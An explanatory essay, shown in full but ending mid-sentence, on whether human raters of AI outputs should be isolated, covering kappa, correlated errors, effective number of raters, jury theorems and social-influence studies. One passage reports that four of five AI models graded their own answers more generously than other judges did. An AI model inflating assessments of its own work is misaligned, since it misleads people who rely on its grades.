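# Should people who evaluate AI outputs be isolated from one another?

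## What human evaluators do, and three meanings of independence

In human evaluation, people judge the output of an AI model. Each person who judges is a rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeller"), and each thing they judge is an item, which can be one answer, a pair of answers or a stretch of written reasoning. Several raters often judge the same item, because any one of them may misread it or interpret the guidelines oddly. Whoever runs the evaluation then has to decide whether those raters may talk or see each other's ratings before giving their own. Papers often describe their raters as "independent" without explaining what they mean, although the word has at least three meanings.

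### The rating task and its uses

A rater usually sees a prompt, one or two answers from a model, and written guidelines. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms of the task. In single-output grading, the rater judges one answer for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity, often with a yes or no. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and marks a win, a loss or a tie. In other tasks, the rater scores an answer on a scale or lists its errors.

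Evaluators' guidelines can be specific. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five AI models' answers to examination-style medical questions. They could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain. Under the guidelines, they were to mark an answer incorrect if it was too vague to check, and to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

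The separate ratings must then be combined into one result. Philipp and colleagues took a simple majority of the physicians who had not abstained. Scores can be averaged instead, but an average can hide a serious objection. Scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 5 average to a respectable 4, even though one rater thought something was badly wrong. Raters also differ in how harsh they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two models of identical quality can receive different scores because a harsher person rated one of them. They give three to five raters per item as typical for separating a model's performance from differences between raters.

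Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child may have. The chatbot gives the right amount for a single dose and says to repeat it every four hours. But it leaves out the daily maximum, and a parent who followed the answer around the clock would give too much. Five raters, working separately, must mark the answer safe or unsafe. Three notice the omission and two do not, so the majority correctly marks the answer unsafe.

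Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish list several uses for such verdicts: fine-tuning data, preference data for reinforcement learning, data for training and aligning automated judges, and labels for quality. Preference data probably has the widest influence. In the OpenAI summarisation project whose ratings they reanalyse, the researchers collected human choices between pairs of summaries, trained a separate reward model to predict which summary a person would prefer, and then trained the summarising model to score well with the reward model. If a chatbot's developer did the same with answers about doses, and most of the raters habitually passed answers that gave no daily limit, the reward model would learn to score such answers well, and training would then reward the chatbot for leaving the limit out.

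Ratings are also used to compare models. Chatbot Arena, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites as an example, collects human votes between pairs of answers on a large scale. Another use is to check automated judges, which are language models instructed to grade other models' output. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the usual check merges several human ratings of each item into a single "gold" label and measures how often the judge matches it.

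Automated judges now do a lot of the grading, and on some tasks the case for paying people to do it is weakening. The best of the nine judges that Philipp and colleagues tested agreed with the physician panel nearly as well as an individual physician agreed with the rest of the panel. But four of the five models that judged their own answers graded them more generously than judges from other model families did. Seven of the nine judges also abstained on about half a percent of answers or fewer, while the physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder.

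The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports larger errors. It updates a test of whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The researchers built an automated judge and tuned it until its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That may be good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether an answer about a dose is safe to show to parents, because the absolute level matters there.

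Collecting more labels also does not make up for a bad judge. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, tested adding automated labels to 200 human-labelled samples. The automated judges too often passed answers that people had failed, and the researchers concluded that large volumes of such labels cannot replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

### Three things called independence

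Isolation is a procedure that stops raters from communicating, or from seeing each other's ratings, before they give their own. An organiser can impose it with separate rooms or separate spreadsheets, and an outsider can check that it happened.

Raters' errors are statistically independent when, among items of the same true quality, knowing one rater's error does not help predict another's. For example, two raters might each miss the problem in 30% of a large set of dose answers that are all unsafe in the same way. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the answers. If they always miss it together, both will miss it in 30%. No organiser can impose statistical independence directly. Real panels mostly fall between these two figures, and statisticians describe where they fall with an error correlation.

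Independence from the developer and the model under test depends on whether the company that built the chatbot also pays the raters, recruits them or chooses what they see. It also depends on whether the raters know whose chatbot it is or how the model rated its own answer.

Any one of these can hold without the others. If the five raters sit in separate rooms, each with a copy of the same dosing chart that lists single doses but no daily maximum, they are completely isolated, yet all five may well mark the answer safe. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study worked in a milder version of this arrangement. They rated without discussion or calibration, but they all saw the same reference answer, taken from a collection of student flashcards, next to the answers they were judging. Where a flashcard was incomplete, ten doctors could have made the same mistake without talking to one another.

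If the five raters sit around one table and hear each other's verdicts, they are not isolated. Their errors may still be unrelated if each has already looked up the dose in a different handbook and won't change their answer. But nobody should plan an evaluation on the assumption that raters will be this stubborn.

A hospital with no ties to the chatbot's developer could run the same exercise on a shared spreadsheet, where each rater sees all earlier verdicts. If the first rater types "safe" and the other four follow, the raters are independent of the developer but in no other sense.

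The reverse also occurs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people labelled each model-written reply independently, without being told where the replies came from. But all three authors work for Upwork, a freelance marketplace, which also recruited the raters and included its own model in the test. Raters who do not know which replies are Upwork's cannot favour them on that basis, but Upwork still wrote the guidelines and chose the conversations.

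Concealment of this kind, usually called blinding, matters even when no company has a stake in the result. The main finding of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) was that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. So when the researchers collected human scores to check their automated judge, they hid from three raters which model had helped produce each piece of work, what its user had heard about the model beforehand, and how the judge had scored it. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, did not know which chatbot they were reviewing, could not see one another's reviews, and recorded their own findings before they saw the automated result. That procedure provides isolation and much of the independence from the model, but no procedure can guarantee that the clinicians'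 errors were unrelated.

### Agreement, and how to calculate it

Evaluators can observe a rater's error directly only if they know the right answer, but they often hire raters because nobody has written it down. However, they can always calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same rating.

The raw percentage flatters the raters. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that people who do not know the answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. In the form given in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, with the symbols simplified, it is

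κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is the share of items on which two raters agreed and C is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose that two of the five raters, A and B, go on to judge 100 dose answers:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
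| **A: safe** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 answers, so P is 0.85. Rater A says "safe" 80% of the time and B 75% of the time. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "safe" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the answers and both would say "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so C is 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A and B achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study averaged slightly higher, at 0.612 across pairs.

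Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose A and B each label 98 of 100 answers safe, but each labels a different two unsafe. They agree on 96 answers, but chance alone would give 96.08, so kappa is −0.02. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure and kappa was −0.01. Interpreting a low kappa therefore requires the raw percentage of agreement and the mix of labels.

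With more than two raters, researchers average kappa over all pairs or use a related statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. Among the three clinicians who rated each conversation in *SAFE-Teen*, alpha was 0.55.

### Agreement is not correctness

None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial for medical readers, says the concern of such methods is "not whether the raters give correct ratings, but rather how closely they agree". The five raters with the same defective dosing chart agree completely and are all wrong. If only two of them had used that chart, the five would have agreed less, but their majority verdict would have been better.

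Wrong labels of this sort get into datasets. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked 46 items on which at least one of two models had contradicted the human label and so been counted as mistaken. In a significant portion of them the human label was wrong, and in a few neither was right. The study did not recheck items on which the models and people agreed, so it would have missed any mistakes they shared.

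Disagreement doesn't prove that a rater made an error either. One person rating an answer about a dose may take "safe" to mean that the stated amount will do no harm, and another that a tired parent could follow the answer all night without doing harm. If the guidelines don't specify which meaning to use, both verdicts are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and they show that it can affect the choice of an automated judge. On one toxicity task, the judge that ranked first when raters had to pick a single label did 30% worse than the best judge when raters could mark every label they found reasonable.

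Raters sometimes disagree because the item leaves out information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular medical criteria. Most cases had only two raters, and physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This suggests that raters should split more often when a question about a child's dose omits the child's weight than when a question has no settled medical answer.

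Complete agreement becomes uncommon with five raters per item. Subasic and colleagues' dataset, UPHELD, contains 30,715 sets of labels, each from five raters. Each rater read a conversation up to a certain point, then a human-written next turn and an alternative, usually from a model. The rater scored how closely the two matched in content and in style, and whether the alternative was a reasonable thing to say. All five raters agreed on only about 25% of data points, and the average kappa was 0.33. Unanimity is rare partly because each added rater is another chance for disagreement. If each rater has a 90% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others, two raters will agree 82% of the time but all five only 59% of the time. The content scale also has five steps, so a single 4 among 5s breaks unanimity. Even so, 0.33 is well below the German physicians' kappa,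 and these raters had detailed instructions informed by pilot studies.

Subasic and colleagues treat disagreement among the raters as a measure of how hard an item is, and the results from their automated judges support this. One judge, which scored on a five-point scale, matched the raters' most common score 34% of the time when only two of the five raters had given that score, and 63% of the time when all five had. Agreement can be read this way only if the raters scored separately, since raters who copy one another will agree on the hard items too.

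## Why raters' errors must not move together

Teams pay for five ratings of the same answer because they expect the raters' mistakes to cancel. One rater may be too harsh and another too lenient, so the average is usually closer to the truth than a single rating. But mistakes cancel only if they differ. If one rater copies another, both ratings contain the same mistake, and averaging them removes none of it.

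### What an average of correlated ratings is worth

Suppose an answer about a child's dose deserves a score of q, and rater i gives it q + eᵢ, where eᵢ is that rater's error. In the simplest case, errors average zero over many items, every rater's errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two raters have the same correlation ρ. A rating with a smaller variance is more precise.

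The average of n ratings has an error of (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so

variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging five raters' scores cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single rater's variance, σ², when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but the variance stays at σ² however many people the evaluator hires when their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

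An average of k fully independent ratings would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for k gives the effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, five raters are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent ones, and a hundred raters are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8. No panel at that correlation can be equivalent to more than 5 independent raters, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of raters, n, grows. This limit exists because each rater's error can be split into a part common to everyone, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the average is then ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, so adding raters shrinks the private term towards zero but leaves the common term unchanged.

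| Raters hired | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

If an evaluator has five raters whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.2, hiring five more would double the cost and add the equivalent of 0.8 of an independent rater. Keeping the same five and reducing ρ to 0.05 would add the equivalent of 1.4.

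*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, by Clemen and Winkler (1985), is the classic treatment of the problem. They allowed the sources' errors to have any joint distribution, with special attention to the normal one, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Survey statisticians had already faced the same problem, since people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble each other. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, credit the idea of an effective sample size to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys.

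The effective number covers only errors that vary from item to item. If all five raters are half a point too lenient on every answer, their average is also half a point too lenient, but the correlations between them won't reveal it, because adding a constant to a rater's scores doesn't change the correlations. A panel with a shared bias is therefore worse than its effective number suggests. To account for this, Li and colleagues split a panel's total error into two terms, one for its average displacement from the reference and one for the variation that remains after averaging.

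### Majority votes

When raters mark answers "safe" or "unsafe", the majority usually decides the result. The best-known mathematics for this case is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the simple version, an odd number of people choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each person decides independently and has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more likely to be right, and that this probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial, and in much of the later literature researchers try either to put them on better premises or to replace them.

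Take five independent raters of dose answers, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so a panel of five mediocre raters is right about 84% of the time. A panel of twenty-five would reach 98%.

If four of the five raters copy the first, the majority verdict is always the first rater's, so the panel is right 70% of the time. Every vote is also 5–0, which makes the verdicts look much more reliable than they are. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, a unanimous "safe" is correct almost 99% of the time when the five raters are independent, but only 70% of the time when four of them copy the first.

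Condorcet's result also implies that when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent raters makes the majority less accurate. If each rater has only a 30% chance of noticing the missing daily maximum, a majority of five independent raters will notice it 16% of the time.

Economists and political scientists began to work seriously on dependent votes in the 1980s. Guillermo Owen showed in 1986 that if voters fall into subgroups whose members' votes are correlated, it can be more reliable to take a majority inside each subgroup and then a majority of the subgroups. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's second conclusion, that a growing group approaches certainty, does not require strict independence. It still holds if the average covariance between members' votes is small enough. A few conversations between raters therefore need not undermine it, but the result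 doesn't help a panel whose members all share a source of error, because their average covariance stays well above zero at any size.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, thought the theorem could not be applied as it stood because its independence premise was plainly false. They blamed that premise for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They proved from weaker premises that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

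Raters' errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anybody, because items differ in difficulty. Some answers contain an error that nearly everyone spots, and others contain one that most people miss. Suppose the share of raters who would judge an item correctly averages 70% across items and varies enough to produce a correlation of 0.2 between two raters' successes. If that share follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, a single rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five raters 76%, and a majority vote of an unlimited crowd 82%. Even the unlimited crowd is slightly less accurate than five raters with fully independent errors, because extra votes only confirm the mistake on items that most people misjudge.

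Larger groups are not always more accurate. Kaniovski (2008) constructed juries with positively correlated votes in which adding members lowers the chance of a correct verdict up to a certain size and then raises it. Whether this happens depends on the exact pattern of dependence between votes, which an organiser will rarely know.

### How copying corrupts quality control

Organisers usually judge their raters by agreement, and copying inflates agreement. If two raters are each right on 70% of items and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Because the only labels are safe and unsafe, raters who are both wrong also agree, so they agree on 58% of items. Chance alone would give 50% agreement if safe and unsafe answers are evenly split and mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Cohen's kappa is then (0.58 − 0.50)/(1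 − 0.50), or 0.16.

Suppose next that the second rater copies the first on a random half of the items and judges the other half alone. They agree on every copied item and on 58% of the rest, or 79% overall. Kappa rises to (0.79 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.58. Neither rater has become more accurate, since a copied verdict is also right 70% of the time.

An organiser who assumed that the raters' errors were independent would badly misjudge their accuracy from this result. For two equally accurate, independent raters judging items split evenly between two labels, kappa equals (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that each is right. A kappa of 0.58 would imply that both raters are about 88% accurate. If the organiser had just rewritten the guidelines, they might credit the new wording for that apparent accuracy.

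Copying also misleads an organiser about which raters to keep. In a panel of five where three people copy the first and the fifth works alone, the majority verdict is always the first rater's, so the copyists always match it. The fifth rater is just as accurate but matches it on 58% of items. An organiser who dismisses whoever disagrees most with the majority will therefore lose the only rater who gives a second opinion.

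More sophisticated weighting does not solve this. The standard method dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. The algorithm commonly starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as provisionally true. It then calculates how often each rater departs from that verdict, separately for each label. It uses those error rates to recalculate the most probable label for every item, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. With two labels, a rater with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). One rater at 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes five at 60%, whose weights of 0.41 add up to about 2.03.

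These weights are correct only if raters' errors are independent among items with the same true label. The algorithm multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which treats each verdict as independent evidence. If three raters give copies of one opinion, the algorithm counts that opinion three times.

Suppose three of the five raters use the same defective dosing chart, always give the same verdict, and are right 70% of the time. The other two work from different handbooks and are right 80% of the time, independently. The trio forms the majority on every item, so its verdict becomes the provisional truth. The algorithm then estimates the trio's accuracy at 100% and the other two raters' accuracy at 62%, which is how often they match the trio (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The next round gives the trio more weight, and the procedure settles on labels that are right 70% of the time while ranking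 the two better raters below the trio. If the organiser had known about the chart and counted the trio as one vote, along the lines of Owen's subgroups, the majority of the three votes would have been right about 86% of the time.

When raters always agree, the organiser cannot tell from the ratings alone whether they are excellent or are all relying on the same faulty chart. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical conference at which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers' errors are independent given a paper's true merit, all of the nominated papers could be acceptable, or none. Human experts have to read the papers to find out, and in the example they accept 120.

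We can also use the experts' verdicts to estimate how many acceptable papers all three reviewers missed. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer found 36, and the second found 6 of those 36, or one in six. The second also found 30 that the first missed. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, those 30 are also one in six of the papers the first missed, so the first missed 180, and all three reviewers missed 150. If their errors are positively correlated, the second found fewer than one in six of the papers the first missed, so all three missed more than 150. In either case, the panel found 120 of at least 270 acceptable papers, or at most 44%. An expert audit of 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated should find at least 36 acceptable ones.

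Organisers tend to recheck the items on which human raters disagree, but this misses errors that all the raters share. An expert should therefore also check some of the unanimous items.

### How correlated real panels are

Much of the recent work measuring shared errors studies AI systems used as reviewers or judges, sometimes comparing them with people. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, Wei and colleagues, December 2026) examined 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held from 2021 to 2025. At these conferences, reviewers first score a paper separately. The paper's authors then reply, the reviewers discuss it, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides. The team ran up to eight language models from different families through these stages and compared their judgements with the recorded human ones.

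Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. Even their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

The effective-number formula turns those ratios into rough estimates of the error correlations themselves. Suppose one model's scores are about as noisy as one person's, as the individual results suggest. Then a panel of eight models can equal 2.4 to 3.0 people only if the correlation between human errors is between 0.07 and 0.25 and the correlation between model errors is between about 0.3 and 0.5. These estimates are inferred rather than measured, and they assume that every pair of reviewers is equally correlated, but they suggest that human reviewers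 are also well short of fully independent.

The AI reviewers moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision, and their shared errors persisted. *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reading each other's reviews brought the models' ratings closer to one another but not to the human ratings. When nine AI systems acted as area chairs, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

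The study's comparison with people uses human judgements as the yardstick, so an error that human reviewers share counts as the truth. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for real flaws that no person mentioned. The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 may therefore be somewhat unfair to the AI panel. The correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is harder to explain away, because that paper scored nine AI judges against fixed labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Over half of the errors on those items came from judges overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the dataset.

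Adding judges hardly helps at that level of correlation. Li and colleagues assembled 32 models for three similar tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on a similar measure. They had more success by changing who sat on the panel. In panels of five or seven judges, they replaced at most two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56%. Human raters might behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that the five people with the best individual scores always make the best panel of five.

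Human raters' errors appear to be mostly individual noise, with only a weak correlation between them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) covers 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, another machine learning conference, each with three public reviews. One reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the mean of the other two, which implies roughly 0.15 between two single reviewers. Ratings of the same paper should correlate partly because both reviewers respond to its quality. If their errors are unrelated to quality, the errors can be no more correlated than the ratings, so 0.15 is a rough ceiling. Three reviewers would then be worth at least 2.3 independent ones. However, the ceiling is not stable, since an analysis of ICLR 2025 that the paper cites found a correlation of 0.41 between two human reviewers.

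If the lower figure is typical, human and AI panels have nearly opposite problems. A single human reviewer is unreliable, but mostly because of errors that other reviewers don't share, so hiring more people helps a good deal. A single AI reviewer can match human opinion as well as a person does, but a second AI reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers in the same group show signs of dependence. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 30 NeurIPS conference papers that each had two committees. Reviewers agreed more with their own committee than with the other one. Discussion within the committees or differences in how the conference assigned reviewers could have caused this. Either way, agreement inside one committee overstates how well a second committee would reproduce its scores.

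### How many raters to hire

Any recommended number of raters depends on an assumption about how correlated their errors are. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, March 2026) summarises Google Research's simulations of how best to spend a fixed annotation budget. It concludes that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten for reliable results that reflect the range of human opinion. The best balance between items and raters depends on the metric. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model matches the majority label generally gains more from extra items than from extra raters, while one who wants to know how opinion is spread needs more raters per item. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

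The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), explains how the simulations worked. For each item, a program drew a set of probabilities from a distribution fitted to a real dataset, for example a 70% chance that a rater would call a comment toxic. It then drew each human rating separately from those probabilities. It drew one simulated model's answers from the same probabilities, so that model imitated the raters perfectly, and mixed noise into the probabilities for a second model. The researchers then checked whether a significance test could tell the two models apart with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

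Items in this simulation can differ in how much they divide opinion, but the ratings of any given item are independent of one another. No rater sees another's label. The program also doesn't track raters across items, so it has no harsh raters who mark down everything.

The team removed part of this second simplification in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), which resampled the records of real raters from three datasets. In one of them, the same people had rated comments for toxicity in batches of 20. When the team kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The number also rose fivefold for three other metrics and doubled for three more.

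Neither set of simulations covers raters who influence one another, because even the follow-up draws raters independently within each batch. If copying produced a correlation of 0.2 between ratings of the same item, ten raters would measure the spread of opinion about as precisely as 3.6 independent ones. Adding more raters with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 5. The advice to hire more than ten people therefore depends on the organiser keeping them from copying one another.

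### Correlation that isolation leaves in place

Isolating raters removes only the correlation between their errors that contact causes. Raters who have never met can still make similar errors because they share a training course, a profession's habits, an ambiguous guideline or an AI system's suggestion. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) analyses experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

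How much isolation helps depends on how much of the correlation between raters' errors comes from contact and how much from common sources. Suppose five raters have an error correlation of 0.4, which makes them equivalent to 1.9 independent raters. If contact accounts for 0.3 of the correlation and common sources for 0.1, separating the raters raises that number to 3.6. If contact accounts for 0.1 and common sources for 0.3, separation raises it only to 2.3, and the organiser would do better to give the raters different handbooks.

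## How raters change one another's ratings

Contact between raters can correlate their errors in several ways. A rater may drift towards a score shown on the screen, or may sensibly decide that a colleague probably knows better. Some raters go along with a group to avoid awkwardness or protect their jobs, and some defer to whoever sounds most certain. Each of these produces a different pattern in the data. Researchers have studied most of these effects in experiments, but seldom with people judging AI models.

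### Seeing an earlier rating

Just seeing a number can anchor a rater's judgment. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues note in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) that many experiments show the first piece of information people receive often influences their decision too much, even when it is clearly irrelevant to the task.

Suppose five raters score the dose answer on a shared spreadsheet where everyone can see the first rater's score. The other four each form an opinion and then, without meaning to, move 30% of the way towards that score. Someone who would have given a 2 sees a 5 and enters 2.9. If the raters had worked separately, the first rater's opinion would make up 20% of the average. Now it makes up (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5, or 44%, and the average is about as precise as one from 3.7 raters working separately.

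In the data, later scores cluster around the first one, but this could happen even if raters don't influence one another, because everyone gives good answers high scores. One way to test for influence is to have a harsh rater go first on a random half of the items. If the other raters' scores are lower on that half, the order must have caused the difference.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, applied the same logic to a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial positive or negative vote and left the rest alone for comparison. According to MIT News, an artificial positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Artificial negative votes attracted some further negative votes, but extra positive votes from readers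 who apparently wanted to correct an unfair score outweighed the harm.

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little sign that artificial votes changed the total by attracting a different sort of voter. The artificial votes did draw attention and more voting, but they also changed the proportion of positive votes within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

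There is little reason to expect the same 25% effect among paid raters, because comments have no correct score and readers were free not to vote. The effect also varied by topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society but not under economics, IT or general news. Still, a single vote, without any argument or pressure, changed how later readers voted. If raters behave like these readers, they will correct a first score that is too harsh but follow one that is too generous. Their errors then won't cancel out, and sharing scores in a spreadsheet will make the whole panel more lenient.

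### Treating other raters' verdicts as evidence

The readers may have drifted towards the number without thinking, or they may have reasoned that a comment someone liked was probably good. A rater with competent colleagues has good reason to think the same way about their ratings, but this can make the panel less informative even as it makes that rater more accurate. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models of the extreme case, called an information cascade, in which people stop using their own information altogether.

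Suppose that safe and unsafe answers are equally common and that each rater's private impression is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The raters announce their verdicts in turn. Each picks the verdict that is more likely to be correct given everything they know, and follows their own impression when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first two raters each think the answer is safe and say so in turn. If the second had thought it unsafe, the two impressions would have balanced, and the second would have said "unsafe". Everyone can therefore work out that both raters thought it was safe.

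The third rater thinks the answer is unsafe, and compares two possibilities:

- If the answer is safe, the chance of these three impressions is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.
- If the answer is unsafe, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

The probability that the answer is safe is then 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%, so the third rater is right to say "safe". The fourth rater knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever their own impression, and so learns nothing from that verdict. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so they say "safe" too, as does everyone after them. After five raters, all five votes are for "safe", but only the first two reflect the raters' own impressions.

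When the first two raters disagree, their impressions cancel and the third starts afresh. Five raters who announce their verdicts in turn would be right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for five isolated raters. The gap widens as the panel grows. Twenty-five isolated raters would be right 98% of the time, but twenty-five who announce in turn would be right only 84% of the time, about as often as five isolated raters. Unanimous verdicts also become more common and much less reliable when raters announce in turn. Five isolated raters would all agree on 17% of items and almost always be right about those. Five who announce in turn would all agree on 58% of items and be wrong on about one in six of those.

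An organiser who checked each rater's accuracy separately might see no problem. Seeing two other opinions raises the third rater's accuracy from 70% to 78%, so paying each rater for their own accuracy would encourage copying. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) states this conclusion in its title.

Real people don't calculate like this, and they usually move only part of the way towards others. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) measured the effects of this movement in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students estimated six facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. For two questions they saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and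 for two they saw everyone's answers. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreement.

When students could see others' answers, their estimates converged, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. They still became more confident in their answers than students who had not seen anyone else's. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, by about one estimate counting in from either end.

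A standard identity explains how people can improve while their group doesn't:

average individual error = error of the average + spread

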